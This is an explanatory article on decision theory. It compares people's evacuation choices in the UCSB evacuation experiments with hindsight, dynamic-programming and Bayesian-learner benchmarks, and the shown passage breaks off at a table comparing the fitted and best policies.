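# Human decisions under an evolving threat compared with Bayes-optimal benchmarks

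## What is a decision under an evolving threat, and what does "optimal" mean?

A decision under an evolving threat is a choice about whether, and when, to act against a danger whose probability keeps changing. For example, a family lives in a coastal town with a storm offshore, and forecasters update the chance that it hits the town every hour. The family can drive inland at any time, but the police close the road behind them, so they can't return until the storm has gone. If they leave and the storm misses, they waste money and several days, but they may lose far more if they stay and it hits. Researchers compute how well a decision maker could possibly do in such situations and use that as a benchmark for people's choices.

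The storm is a stochastic threat, meaning that chance affects its course, so even someone who knew everything about how storms move could give only probabilities. The strike likelihood, written P, is the current probability that the storm hits, and it runs from 0 (a certain miss) to 1 (a certain strike). Because the household must choose again with each forecast, it faces a sequential decision, a series of choices in which each one affects what can be chosen later. The household can still leave after staying another hour, but it cannot undo a decision to leave.

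The laboratory study of this problem goes back to the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, where Crews (2012) computed the best way to act in a generic disaster for a master's thesis, *Determining Optimal Evacuation Decision Policies For Disasters*. Crews's adviser, Emily Craparo, also collaborated with the physicist Jean Carlson's group at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In May 2012 the collaborators sat 50 students at computers that displayed a changing strike likelihood and a button for evacuating. *Measuring and Modeling Behavioral Decision Dynamics in Collective Evacuation* (Carlson, Alderson and colleagues, 2013) reported this experiment. Carlson's group ran another experiment in March 2015. *Collective Decision Dynamics in Group Evacuation* (Nguyen, Han and colleagues, 2016) described what people did in it, and a companion paper with the same main title (Schlesinger,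 Nguyen and colleagues, 2016) compared their decisions with computed benchmarks.

### Choosing once and choosing later

A policy specifies whether to leave or wait in every situation that can arise. "Leave as soon as P reaches 0.7" and "never leave" are both policies. For hurricanes, Regnier and Harr, in *Assessment of the Value of Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts*, define a policy as a designated action for "every possible tropical cyclone scenario".

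Comparing policies requires assigning a loss to each possible outcome. A policy's expected loss is the average of these losses weighted by their probabilities, and the optimal policy is the one with the lowest expected loss given what the decision maker can know at each moment. The losses are hard to set outside the laboratory. *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* describes how officials who can order an evacuation must weigh risks to life against costly false alarms. In the 2015 experiment, the researchers chose the losses. Participants began each trial with 10 points and lost all 10 if they were at home when the disaster struck, 6 if they were in the shelter when it struck, 2 if they were in the shelter when it missed, and none if they were at home when it missed.

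Suppose the household faces these losses and must decide now, with no chance to reconsider. If it leaves, it loses 6P + 2(1 − P) = 2 + 4P points on average. If it stays, it loses 10P. The two are equal at P = 1/3, so at P = 0.4, where most trials of the 2015 experiment began, the household should leave, losing 3.6 points on average instead of 4.0. Regnier and Harr start from a simpler one-off calculation of the same type, the cost/loss problem. Protection costs C, an unprotected strike causes a loss L, and the rule is to protect if C < pL, where p is the probability of a strike.

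Now let the household wait an hour for the next forecast. Before that forecast it holds a prior probability of 0.4 that the storm will hit. Say that 70% of the storms that go on to hit turn toward the coast during this hour, against 20% of the storms that go on to miss (the numbers are invented for the example). If the household then sees the storm turn, Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability, the revised belief after the evidence:

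0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.7

The top of the fraction is the chance that the storm turns and hits, and the bottom is the chance that it turns at all. If the storm does not turn, the same rule puts the chance of a hit at 0.12 / 0.60, or 0.2.

Weighted by how often each occurs, those two posteriors average 0.4, which is where the household started. A well-made forecast can move P either way, but its expected effect on P is always zero. Waiting helps because the household can act on the forecast. At 0.7 it leaves, with an expected loss of 4.8 points, and at 0.2 it stays, with an expected loss of 2.0. The average is 0.4 × 4.8 + 0.6 × 2.0 = 3.12 points, against 3.6 for leaving at once. The difference of 0.48 points is the value of waiting, meaning the fall in expected loss from keeping the choice open until more is known.

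So for the same storm, P and prices, a household should leave if it can choose only once but stay if it can choose again in an hour. An observer who knows only the P at which somebody left cannot tell whether leaving was a mistake.

A decision maker who redoes the one-off calculation at every forecast, each time as though no more forecasts were coming, would still leave too soon. Regnier and Harr (2006), in *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall*, estimated the cost of this error using a model of hurricane movement built from historical tracks. In their examples, with Norfolk, Virginia, and Galveston, Texas, as targets, planning for future forecasts reduced expected costs by up to 8% compared with repeated one-off decisions. The saving is modest and depends on each decision maker's costs and options.

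How much people learn by waiting also depends on the threat, and for Atlantic storms they learn a lot. The US National Hurricane Center issues a forecast every six hours. In 2025, its forecasts of a storm's position were off by an average of 162 nautical miles five days ahead and 20 nautical miles twelve hours ahead (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026, *Forecast Verification Report*).

There are, however, two reasons to hurry. The first is time pressure, the risk that the disaster strikes before the person has acted. If half of all strikes in the household's example came before the next forecast, the expected loss of waiting would rise from 3.12 to 3.68 points, and leaving at once would again be the better choice. The second is that real evacuations take time, so people have to decide long before the storm arrives. *What Is Six Hours Worth?* (Regnier, 2020) reports a typical lead time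 of 48 to 72 hours for such decisions and finds that in some regions, each six-hour reduction in lead time can lower the rate of false alarms by more than 10%.

Resource pressure is the risk that the places of safety fill up before the person acts. Suppose the shelter has a 60% chance of filling before the next forecast, whatever that forecast says. Waiting then loses about 3.65 points, and the household should again go now. The UCSB researchers varied this pressure by changing the number of shelter places for their 50 participants.

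When neither pressure is present, waiting adds no risk. Each trial in the 2015 experiment began with a safe window of 20 half-second steps, during which the disaster could not strike, and the screen marked where the window ended. In a trial with a place for everybody, a participant who left at the end of the window was as safe as one who left at the beginning, and had seen more news. An early exit means leaving while waiting still adds no risk and later news could still change the decision.

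### Good decisions and good outcomes

A decision is good if it had the lowest expected loss given what the person could know at the time, whereas its outcome is good if the choice looks right afterwards. When the threat is stochastic, the two often differ, and the "success rates" in the UCSB papers measure outcomes.

Run 42 of the 2012 experiment is the clearest example of how scoring by outcome can misjudge a decision. The strike likelihood climbed to 0.9, then dropped quickly, and the disaster missed. All 50 participants had already left. Carlson and colleagues counted leaving before a miss as unsuccessful, so every participant failed and the run ranked as the hardest of the 47. Yet somebody who leaves at a strike likelihood of 0.9 will be right about nine times in ten. The scoring also errs in the other direction, because a participant who leaves in the first second for no reason counts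 as successful if the run ends in a strike.

Nguyen and colleagues used nearly the same definition for the 2015 experiment, where success meant being in the shelter when the disaster struck or at home when it missed. Nobody succeeded in the nine hardest trials, and everybody did in the 28 easiest. How hard a trial was depended partly on luck, which all its participants shared because they watched the same P rise and fall. Averaging out that luck would have taken more trials, not more participants in each. People who decided alone, with enough shelter space for everyone, had a success rate of 0.776. Because luck affected success, this does not mean that 22% of their decisions were bad.

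Total scores over a whole session are a better guide because luck partly evens out across dozens of trials, but they're still rough. Carlson and colleagues fitted a rule linking P to the chance of leaving for each participant in the 2012 experiment, and two people with nearly identical rules finished with 2,590 and 2,270 points. The researchers favour the explanation that the fitted rules leave out when in a run a person left, though some of the gap may be chance.

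### Best compared with what?

The most demanding benchmark is perfect hindsight: leaving in every trial that ends in a strike and staying home in every trial that ends in a miss. Schlesinger and colleagues give its score as 920 points over the 128 trials with usable data in the 2015 experiment. A strike leaves at most 4 of the 10 points and a miss leaves all 10, so that total implies 60 strikes and 68 misses. Because hindsight uses the ending of each trial, a policy could match it only by luck, which makes it useful as an upper limit on scores but a poor standard for judging reasoning.

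A fairer benchmark is the best policy for someone who knows how fast P tends to move and when a strike becomes possible, but not how the present trial will end. This is what "optimal policy" means in the strict sense, and Crews solved a problem of this kind. Schlesinger and colleagues took a shortcut by searching a family of simple rules, each linking P to a chance of leaving, for the one that would have scored best on the disasters the participants actually faced. That rule scored 812 points. Picking the rule after seeing the disasters inflates its score. However, the strict optimum could well be above 812, because a rule that uses only P ignores the clock and so cannot take advantage of the safe window.

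Real participants started without that knowledge, and in the 2012 experiment the researchers deliberately hid the process behind the changing likelihood from them. They can therefore be compared with a Bayesian learner, which starts with prior probabilities about which rules work and revises them after every trial. Its expected score was 803 points. The household uses Bayes' rule to revise its belief about one storm, whereas the learner uses it to revise its belief about which rule works, based on past storms. Participants did not have to do the household's calculation, because the screen showed them P, but they did have to learn how to act on it.

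How well people appear to do depends heavily on the benchmark. The average participant in the 2015 experiment scored 763 points, which is 83% of the hindsight score and 95% of the learner's. Neither percentage can be taken at face value, because shelter was scarce or people evacuated in groups in many of the 128 trials, while the learner's score assumes a person acting alone with ample shelter space. Scores also span a narrower range than the percentages suggest. By the point values above, someone who never left would have scored 680. Someone who left at the first moment of every trial, and always found a place, would have scored 784, which is more than the average participant and only 28 points below the best fixed rule that Schlesinger and colleagues found.

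## How was people's behaviour under such a threat measured?

In the two UCSB experiments, computers logged when each person clicked and what was on the screen at that moment. Surveys taken after a real disaster depend instead on people's memories of when they left and what they knew.

### The 2012 experiment

Carlson and colleagues adapted software that Michael Kearns and Stephen Judd had provided from their experiments on how people solve problems together over a network. The 50 students used it to play 47 runs of up to a minute each. Each student began every run with 100 points and could lose some or all of them, depending on whether the disaster struck and where they were when the run ended. A student who stayed home lost no points if the disaster missed.

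The screen showed the likelihood of a strike as a row of ten circles, updated once a second. Four filled circles meant a 40% chance. The likelihood came from a simulated threat that moved toward a target while drifting sideways at random. The disaster struck only if the threat touched the target.

The shelter had 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 beds, depending on the run. Some runs ended at exactly 60 seconds, and others could end at any moment between 30 and 60 seconds. A red box on the progress bar marked the period in which the disaster could strike, so students knew which kind of run they were in.

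Clicking the evacuate button was final. A student who clicked while a shelter bed was free got it, and one who clicked too late spent the rest of the run in transit, with a loss between those for home and shelter. The screen displayed the loss table, and the researchers switched among three versions to simulate disasters of different severity. They chose the values so that nobody could win by always leaving or always staying.

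Students could find out how full the shelter was only from a second tab, which showed between one and ten neighbours. Clicking on a neighbour revealed whether that person was at home, in transit or in a numbered bed. If a neighbour was in bed 18, at least 18 beds were taken. Students rarely used this tab, and made 99% of their decisions to leave from the tab with the circles.

The 47 runs used only 23 different paths of P. The researchers repeated many of the paths with other bed counts or end times, so that runs with identical news could be compared. A leader board at the front of the room ranked everybody, and cumulative scores determined the pay.

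### The 2015 experiment

The second session, on 13 March 2015, also had 50 participants. Nguyen and colleagues gave them 16 practice trials and then 144 main trials, each lasting 20 to 60 half-second steps (10 to 30 seconds). Recording problems spoiled 16 main trials, leaving 128 for analysis. P started between 0.3 and 0.5. Each trial stopped when P reached 0 or 1, which could not happen during the safe window of 20 steps.

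There were 48 different paths of P, and participants did not know when a path was repeated. Schlesinger and colleagues give 342 points as the best possible score over the 48 paths, which implies that 23 ended in a strike and 25 in a miss.

Since students had mostly ignored the second tab in 2012, the researchers put everything on one screen. It included a panel with one rectangle per shelter bed, which turned red when someone took that bed. The shelter had 5, 25 or 50 beds. In individual trials, a click immediately sent the participant to the shelter if it had room. In group trials, participants belonged to groups of 5 or 25, and a click was a vote. Depending on the trial, the whole group left at the first vote, at a majority, or only once every member had voted.

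This time there was a single loss table, in points out of the 10 that each participant received at the start of a trial:

| | Disaster strikes | Disaster misses |
|---|---|---|
| At home | 10 | 0 |
| In the shelter | 6 | 2 |

In a one-off choice, staying loses 10P points on average and leaving loses 2 + 4P, so leaving is better by 6P − 2 points. This advantage is 3.4 points at P = 0.9 but only 0.4 at the usual starting value of P = 0.4, so the table gave people little reason to think hard about their first move. It also lacked the 2012 safeguard against always leaving.

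### From exits to evacuation rates

The number of people who leave at each displayed likelihood depends on how ready they are to go, but also on how long they look at that likelihood and how many of them are still at home. A histogram of these exits therefore can't show on its own what makes people leave.

In an invented example, P stays at 0.4 for 20 steps, and 2% of the people still at home leave in each step. Out of 50 people, about 17 go. Then P jumps to 0.9, and half of the remaining 33 leave in a single step, which is also about 17. The histogram has equal bars at 0.4 and 0.9, although people were 25 times as likely to leave in a step at 0.9. It also omits everyone who never left, even though someone who stayed through ten steps at 0.6 gives evidence by turning down ten chances to leave.

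The evacuation rate corrects for this. For each displayed likelihood, let H be the number of time steps that people spent at home while seeing it, added up over all people and trials, and let J be the number of those steps in which the person left. The evacuation rate is J/H. For example, in step 34 of trial 19 of the 2015 experiment, five circles were filled, 31 people were still at home, and one of them left. That step adds 31 to H and 1 to J for the likelihood 0.5. Taken alone, it gives a rate of 1/31, or about 3%.

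One step is thin evidence, and Carlson and colleagues used an estimate that allows for small counts. They started from the assumption that every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible and revised it by Bayes' rule, which gives

estimated rate = (J + 1) / (H + 2)

with a standard deviation of √[(J + 1)(H − J + 1) / ((H + 2)²(H + 3))]. The effect is the same as adding one imaginary person who left and one who stayed. For the step in trial 19 the estimate is 2/33, or 6%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, so that step alone settles very little. With 100 exits out of 3,100 chances, the estimate and the plain fraction would both be about 3%. Schlesinger and colleagues used the plain fraction for the 2015 experiment. In trials with too few beds, they also stopped counting once the shelter was full, because people who cannot leave aren't choosing to stay.

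Steps lasted one second in the 2012 experiment and half a second in the 2015 experiment, so their rates per step can't be compared without conversion. For example, a rate of 10% per half-second is 19% per second.

A weakness of the rate is that it adjusts for how many people are still at home but not for which people they are. In 2012 the rate fell between P = 0.8 and P = 0.9, even though the danger was greater. Carlson and colleagues attribute this to differences between people, since those who leave readily have already gone by then and those who remain are slow to leave at any likelihood. The curves fitted to individual participants show no such systematic drop.

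Pooling also discards timing. A step at 0.4 counts the same whether it comes at the start of a trial, when waiting is safe, or at the end, when the disaster may strike in the next half-second. A few people leaving in the first seconds barely change a rate calculated over thousands of steps in which nobody left. Studying early exits therefore requires exit times as well as rates.

Half a second is also little time to notice a change and click. Some of the 2015 exits fall on steps where the screen showed a likelihood of 0. Nguyen and colleagues found that P had been much higher one step before, so those people had probably reacted to the earlier number. For their predictive model, they moved an exit back by one step whenever P had just dropped by 0.2 or more. Some clicks also registered at P = 1, when the trial was already over, because of delays in the system or in people's reactions, and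 the researchers counted them.

### How strongly the likelihood moved people

In both experiments, people responded mainly to the circles. In 2012, exits peaked sharply at a P of 0.7, and about 90% of them came before P went above 0.8. In the 2015 individual trials with a bed for everybody, the most common likelihood at exit was 0.6 and the mean was 0.65. People saw a likelihood of 0.4 most often, but the evacuation rate at that level was close to zero. From 0.5 upward the rate climbed to a peak at 0.7, dipped, and rose again at 1. The dip probably occurred, as in 2012, because the people most ready to leave had already gone.

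The 2012 and 2015 studies used different loss tables and showed participants different likelihoods, and the 2012 histogram pools runs with every number of beds and both kinds of end time. The two peaks therefore don't establish that the 2015 participants were more cautious.

Single trials show that people responded to the likelihood, P, but that it doesn't explain every exit. In trial 19, which had 50 beds, a batch of people left almost immediately, and then nobody left while P stayed near 0.3. Around step 30, P began to climb steadily and exits resumed, and everyone had left by step 50. The second wave followed the rise in P, but the first did not follow P. In trial 22, which had 25 beds and ended with the disaster missing, P hovered between 0.4 and 0.5 until step 20 and then jumped to 0.6. People rushed to leave, and all the beds were taken by step 22. Because the jump came just as the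 safe window closed and beds were scarce, the effect of the likelihood in that trial can't be separated from the pressure of limited time and beds.

Group trials show less clearly how individuals decide. When a group leaves at the first vote, one person's click makes the other 4 or 24 members leave too, so the likelihood at which they would have left is unknown. The recorded votes come disproportionately from the people quickest to leave. The best evidence of individual behaviour is the sixteen individual trials from 2015 with 50 beds.

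### Limits of the data

Each experiment was a single session with 50 people from one campus. The 2015 group, aged 19 to 31, had 37 men, 7 women and 6 people who gave another answer or none. The researchers did not release the make-up of the 2012 group. Few people in either group had children, elderly parents, a house or other things that affect real evacuation decisions.

The 50 participants also provided fewer than 50 independent observations. They all faced the same chance events in each trial, and they could influence one another even when each decided alone. In 2015 everyone could see the shelter filling up, including in trials where it could not run out, and everyone learned their rank after each trial. The formula for the standard deviation treats each person's decision at each step as an independent coin toss, so it understates the real uncertainty. For their fitted curves, both teams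 used the better method of resampling whole runs or trials, but this still cannot show how much the results would have varied with a different group of 50. All participants also met the trials in the same order, which makes it hard to separate the effects of learning from those of the particular trials.

The experiments deliberately limited what participants knew. The software rounded P down to the nearest tenth, so three filled circles could mean anything from 0.30 to just under 0.40. The one-off break-even point under the 2015 loss table is 1/3, which falls inside that range, so a participant who saw three circles could not tell which side of it P was on. An empty row could appear while the danger was still as high as 9%. Neither display kept a record of earlier values. In 2012, the researchers hid how the threat moved because the public rarely knows this about a real storm. Participants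 could learn how fast P tends to change only by playing, so some of what looks like poor judgement may be a lack of information.

Some participants in the 2015 study may also have played without a clear idea of how much a mistake would lower their score. The researchers showed the loss table only briefly during training and played it down, partly because the values had made little difference in 2012 and partly so that they could vary other things. Attentive participants could have worked out the values again from the running score. Practice may not have helped, because the practice trials had a button for leaving the shelter and the main trials did not, so people practised a game in which they could reverse a decision to take shelter.

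The two 2016 papers also differ on pay, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as based on the final score and Schlesinger and colleagues as based on the final ranking. If pay depended on rank, participants who were far behind had a reason to gamble, and the policy with the lowest expected loss would not have been the best one for them.

The counts of individual trials do not add up. Nguyen and colleagues report 46, but their breakdown of 16 trials with 50 beds, 13 with 25 and 15 with 5 comes to 44. Schlesinger and colleagues also report 46. Their methods list only 5 trials with 5 beds, but their results analyse 15, so the 5 is almost certainly a slip. Correcting it still leaves two trials unexplained. The counts of group trials do add up, to 82. The discrepancy matters little for the comparison with the benchmarks, because the papers agree on the 16 individual trials with 50 beds.

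The 2012 experiment was published in *PLOS ONE* in February 2014, with the raw data available on request. Two 2016 preprints reported on the 2015 experiment, and peer-reviewed versions came later. After a 2017 conference paper, *Modeling Individual and Group Evacuation Decisions During Wildfires* (Nguyen, Schlesinger and colleagues, 2019) combined the modelling from both preprints in the journal *Fire Technology*. Its abstract covers the models of behaviour but doesn't mention the Bayesian learner, so the benchmark scores still come from the 2016 preprint.

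## What would a decision maker who knew the threat do?

The optimal policy is the best one for someone who knows how the threat moves and where it is now, but not how the trial will end. The disasters in the UCSB experiments followed rules simple enough that such a person could compute the best time to leave.

### How the simulated threat moves

The threat moves across a flat map toward a target that represents the community. It drifts sideways at random, within a limit that Carlson and colleagues call its volatility, and its forward movement sets the timing.

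In the 2012 runs with a fixed end, the threat advanced at a constant pace, while in the other 2012 runs its forward steps varied in length. According to Nguyen and colleagues, both the forward and the sideways steps varied within limits in the 2015 experiment. The safe window follows from those limits, because even a threat that always took the longest possible forward step would need 20 steps to reach the target.

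The strike likelihood P is the share of the threat's possible future paths that end on the target, with each path weighted by its probability. In a simple example, the threat is three steps from the coast and at each step moves one place left or right with equal probability. A small town lies on the coast, one place to the right of the threat's current position. Three of the eight equally likely paths reach the town, those with two moves right and one left, so P is 3/8.

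If the first move is to the right, four paths remain, two of them reach the town, and P rises to 1/2. If it is to the left, four paths remain, only one reaches the town, and P falls to 1/4. The average of 1/2 and 1/4 is 3/8, which must equal the value at the start because the first move sorts the eight paths into two sets of four without changing how many reach the town. The same reasoning applies to any threat that follows fixed rules of chance, however many steps it takes, and it is why the household's forecast had no expected effect on P. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value a martingale.

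A rise in P therefore gives no reason to expect another rise. Someone who has watched P go from 0.4 to 0.6 has learned that the danger is greater, but the 0.6 already includes any further increase they could foresee. P can still climb for many steps in a row by chance, as it did in trial 19 of the 2015 experiment.

This applies to the exact value of P. The software rounded P down to a tenth for the circles on the screen, so they showed a threat about 0.05 too low on average if P was spread evenly within each tenth.

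### Where the one-off rule goes wrong

Under the 2015 losses, staying home costs 10P points on average and leaving costs 2 + 4P, so a person who can choose only once should leave when P is above 1/3. The threshold depends on just two differences. Leaving before a miss wastes 2 points, and leaving before a strike saves 4 (a loss of 6 instead of 10). If w is the waste and s the saving, leaving is better when sP > w(1 − P), which means when

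P > w / (w + s) = 2 / (2 + 4) = 1/3.

This assumes that the decision maker takes points at face value. Someone who minds losing all 10 points as much as a loss of 20 would compare 20P with 2 + 4P and leave when P is above 1/8. Someone who enjoys a gamble would hold out longer.

Since P started between 0.3 and 0.5, a person who applied the one-third rule at every step would have left home within the first half-second of most 2015 trials. The rule goes wrong because 10P is the average loss from staying home to the end, but a person who stays for one more step may still leave at the next. The true loss from staying depends on what the person will do later, which in turn depends on what they would do after that.

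### Working backwards from the end

The way out is to start at the end, where there are no more choices to make. Let V be the lowest expected loss that a person still at home can achieve from the present situation. Then

V(now) = the smaller of 2 + 4P and the average of V(next),

where the average runs over everything that could happen in the next step, weighted by its probability. Once the disaster has struck, V is 10 for someone at home, and once it has missed, V is 0. With those two values one can compute V for the last step at which a choice is possible, then for the step before it, and so on back to the start. This method is backward induction, and dynamic programming, which the mathematician Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s, is the general technique built on it.

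In a small example, P starts at 0.4 and then moves up or down by 0.2 twice, with equal chances each time. The person can leave before the first move, after it, or after the second. The disaster strikes or misses only after that last chance to leave. A bed is guaranteed throughout.

| Moves so far | P | Expected loss if the person leaves now | Expected loss if the person stays and then chooses well | Better action |
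|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 5.2 | 8.0 | leave |
| 2 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 4.0 | leave |
| 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | stay |
| 1 | 0.6 | 4.4 | 4.4 | tie |
| 1 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 | stay |
| 0 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 | stay |

After the second move the person has one last choice, so the one-third rule applies, and the person leaves at 0.8 or 0.4 and stays at 0. One move earlier, at P = 0.2, the next value will be 0.4 or 0. A person who waits will lose 3.6 on average in the first case and nothing in the second, for an average of 1.8 overall. That is better than leaving at once (2.8). It is also slightly better than deciding at 0.2 to stay for good (2.0), because a person who waits can still leave if P climbs back to 0.4.

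At P = 0.6, the next value will be 0.8 or 0.4. The losses at those values, 5.2 and 3.6, average 4.4, the same as the loss from leaving immediately. Waiting has no benefit here because new information helps only if it might change the decision, and the person will leave whichever way P moves.

Waiting at the start leads to a loss of 4.4 or 1.8 points with equal probability, an average of 3.1. Leaving at once leads to a loss of 3.6, so waiting reduces the average loss by 0.5 points. The one-third rule, applied at the start, would have meant leaving at once and missing that reduction.

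A quicker calculation gives the same figure. Someone who plans to leave at the last safe moment loses as many points as someone who leaves at once, except when P has by then fallen below 1/3 and they stay home instead. They then save (2 + 4P) − 10P, or 2 − 6P, points on average. The value of waiting is the average of that saving, counted as zero whenever P ends above 1/3. In the example, P ends at 0 a quarter of the time, when the saving is 2 points, so waiting is worth 0.5 points.

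The formula also limits how much a person can gain by waiting. Waiting would help most if the outcome were fully revealed before the last safe moment. A person who started at P = 0.4 would then save the 2 points otherwise wasted in each miss. Misses make up 60% of cases, so waiting could gain at most 1.2 points on average, out of the 10 at stake. Anyone who left at the first moment of a 2015 trial that started at 0.4 gave up between zero and 1.2 points on average, so one such trial would hardly affect a person's score.

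### Why waiting cannot hurt in the safe window

The recursion uses expected losses, so people who fear large losses might have no reason to follow it. Comparing outcomes in every trial, rather than on average, avoids this objection for the safe window.

Suppose Ann and Bob play a 2015 individual trial with 50 beds. Ann leaves at step 1. Bob decides to leave at step 18, whatever the screen shows. The disaster cannot strike in the first 20 steps, and there is a bed for everyone, so Bob reaches the shelter just as surely as Ann does. They therefore get the same result in every possible trial, each losing 6 points if the disaster strikes and 2 if it misses.

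Now suppose Bob keeps his plan, except that at step 18 he will look at the screen and stay home if the danger has fallen so far that he would rather not leave. His result differs from Ann's only when he prefers it to, given his own taste for risk and the latest news. So by his own judgment, Bob can't be worse off for having waited, and he is better off if there is any chance that the news will change his mind. Decision theorists say that waiting weakly dominates leaving at once.

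The argument doesn't depend on the one-third threshold. In the worked example, a person who dreads a total loss and would leave at any P above 1/8 still gains 0.5 points by waiting, because the only end point at which anybody stays is P = 0, where even the most fearful person stays. A gambler who leaves only when P is above 0.7 gains too. Bob also doesn't need to know how P moves or to trust the circles very far. If he thinks they are worthless, he can leave at step 18 and end up in the same position as Ann.

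The comparison holds only if the window is safe, the bed is certain, and leaving late carries no greater penalty than leaving early. Bob must also have time to click, so he picks step 18 rather than step 20, which gives him a second to react at half a second a step. If there are fewer beds than people, the comparison no longer holds, because Ann might take the bed Bob was counting on.

Taking longer to decide can also reduce what a decision maker earns. *Time-varying decision boundaries* (Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues, 2017) analyses a problem in which a financial adviser watches an asset's price go up or down, step by step, and can stop at any point to recommend buying or selling. Each observation is free, but the adviser earns a commission for every correct recommendation and could spend the extra time on the next asset. An evacuee might have a similar reason to be quick if leaving brought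 the next trial closer. In the 2015 experiment it didn't, because each trial ran until the threat reached the target, and a participant who left at step 1 still had to watch the remaining steps.

### After the window closes

Once the disaster can strike, every further step at home carries a risk, and weighing that risk against the value of new information requires the full recursion.

In a modified version of the example, P is 0.4, the window has just closed, and the threat arrives before the next update with probability h. If it arrives, a person still at home loses 4 points on average. If it doesn't, P moves to 0.6 or 0.2 and the person makes one last choice, with expected losses of 4.4 and 2.0, or 3.2 on average. The expected loss is 3.2 + 0.8h for waiting and 3.6 for leaving, so waiting is better if h is below one half. At P = 0.6, the expected loss is 4.4 + 1.6h for waiting and 4.4 for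 leaving. The two choices tied in the earlier example, but here any chance of a strike before the next update makes leaving better.

So the best policy has no single threshold. In the safe window, leaving is never better than waiting, however high P is. Just after the window, the threshold in this example is between 0.4 and 0.6, and at the last choice it is 1/3. Thresholds that fall as time runs out are a familiar result for such wait-or-go problems. As Malhotra and colleagues recount, Rapoport and Burkheimer computed the best policy for a person who could buy only a fixed number of observations, and found that the evidence needed to stop falls as fewer observations remain. Frazier and Yu found the same pattern for a deadline that arrives at a random time, which is closer to the position of somebody at home after the safe window.

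Crews modeled evacuation as a Markov decision problem, a series of choices in which the present state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. Crews used dynamic programming to find the best policies and examined how they change with the cost of evacuating and the uncertainty of the disaster. The small example shows why both factors matter.

If leaving before a miss loses 4 points instead of 2, the one-off threshold rises from 1/3 to 1/2. A person at P = 0.6 after one move should then wait, where before they would have been indifferent. Waiting now loses 4.8 points on average and leaving loses 5.2, because P may fall to 0.4, where staying is now the better choice. After the window closes, this person should keep waiting at 0.6 unless the chance of a strike or miss before the next update is above one in three. With the original losses, any such chance was enough reason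 to leave.

The value of waiting depends on how far P can still move. With moves of 0.1 instead of 0.2, P ends at 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2, and the value of waiting drops from 0.5 points to 0.2. With moves of 0.03, waiting has no value because P can't fall below 1/3 in two steps. After the window closes, a person at 0.4 who expects a move of 0.1 should accept at most a 20% chance that the threat arrives first, compared with 50% for a move of 0.2. A more volatile threat is harder to predict, so a person who has time to watch it gains more by doing so.

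### Is it best to wait for near certainty?

According to Carlson and colleagues, when shelter is abundant and information is precise, the optimal rule is to leave only when P exceeds a threshold just below 1.0, meaning that a strike is almost certain.

Holding out for near certainty would be right if P always came close to 0 or 1 while there was still time to act. But if P is 0.8 at the last moment for choosing, a person who holds out for 0.99 loses 8 points on average under the 2015 losses, and a person who goes loses 5.2. For the 2012 runs, the researchers calculated the total score of an imaginary player who leaves as soon as P passes a fixed threshold, ignoring the number of beds and the time pressure. The best threshold was between 0.6 and 0.7, which suggests that P was ambiguous late in the run often enough to matter. With higher thresholds, the disaster too often struck while the player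 was still at home.

A fixed threshold of 0.65 is a compromise, though. It is too low in the early seconds, when waiting carries no penalty, and too high at the last choice if the losses resemble those of 2015. For the six 2012 runs that lasted exactly 60 seconds and had a bed for everybody, Carlson and colleagues describe the optimum better, as waiting until immediately before the disaster could strike and deciding then. This follows from the argument about Ann and Bob, and it holds whether or not P has become decisive by then.

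Outside the laboratory, the last safe moment to evacuate often comes while the forecast is still vague, because roads take a long time to clear. *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* estimates the effect for Atlantic hurricanes. With typical clearance times, officials who will accept no more than a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane that hits must expect at least 76% of their evacuations to be false alarms, and in some places more than 90%. The average probability of a strike when they give the order is therefore 24% or lower. These officials may still be following the best policy open to them, which is to wait as long as is safe, because a large city cannot safely wait very long.

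### What the optimum takes for granted

The full solution assumes more knowledge than participants had. Nguyen and colleagues say that one can determine the optimal strategy if one knows the current state of the process behind the likelihood. That state is the threat's position on the map, which participants never saw; they had only the rounded P and a clock.

P and the clock are a poor substitute for knowing the threat's position. In the toy version with the town on the coast, P is 1/2 when the threat is two steps away and directly in line with the town, and also when it is one step away and one place to the side. The display shows the same five circles in both cases. In the first, the person learns nothing from the next move, because P will be 1/2 again whichever way the threat goes. In the second, the person learns the outcome from the next move, but too late to act. The 2015 clock didn't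 separate such cases well, because the threat's forward steps varied and a trial at step 30 might have one step left or thirty.

Participants also had to guess how far P tends to move, and the value of news depends on that. Malhotra and colleagues found that when some trials in their task carry no information, and the adviser can't tell in advance which ones, the best policy is to demand less and less evidence as a trial goes on, until the adviser picks either option. This is because a long stretch without a clear signal suggests that the trial is uninformative. Similarly, someone who has watched P sit at 0.4 for 25 steps could reasonably conclude that this threat moves slowly and that they would gain less by waiting than they had thought.

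It would therefore be unfair to mark people down for missing the exact optimum late in a trial. That objection does not apply to the safe window, because the comparison between Ann and Bob holds even for people who know nothing about how the threat moves.

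## How is the perfect Bayesian learner built, and how good a benchmark is it?

Schlesinger and colleagues' Bayesian learner is a simulated player that, like the participants, has to learn by playing which policies work. They call its choices the Bayesian optimal strategy, but "optimal" is too strong, because the player can choose only among policies of one simple shape and ignores the points when choosing.

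### A family of policies with two parameters

Every policy in the family has the form

q = aP^b

where q is the chance that a person who is still at home leaves in one half-second step. The parameter a is the chance of leaving when P = 1, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as P drops. With b = 1, halving P halves the chance of leaving. With b = 6, halving P divides it by 64. Two people who follow the same policy in the same trial may still leave at different times, because the policy gives only a chance of leaving.

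For the 2012 data, Carlson and colleagues had used a curve with three parameters that levels off at high likelihoods. Schlesinger and colleagues found no levelling off in 2015, so they dropped a parameter. They then chose the a and b that make the observed exits in the sixteen individual trials with 50 beds most probable. In the notation used for evacuation rates, this means maximising the sum of J ln q + (H − J) ln(1 − q) over the displayed likelihoods. This gave a = 0.88 and b = 5.41, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.27 from refitting the curve to 1,000 resampled sets of trials.

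The best-scoring fixed policy in the family has a = 1 and b = 5.90. The two policies give these chances of leaving in one step:

| Strike likelihood P | Policy fitted to people | Best fixed policy |
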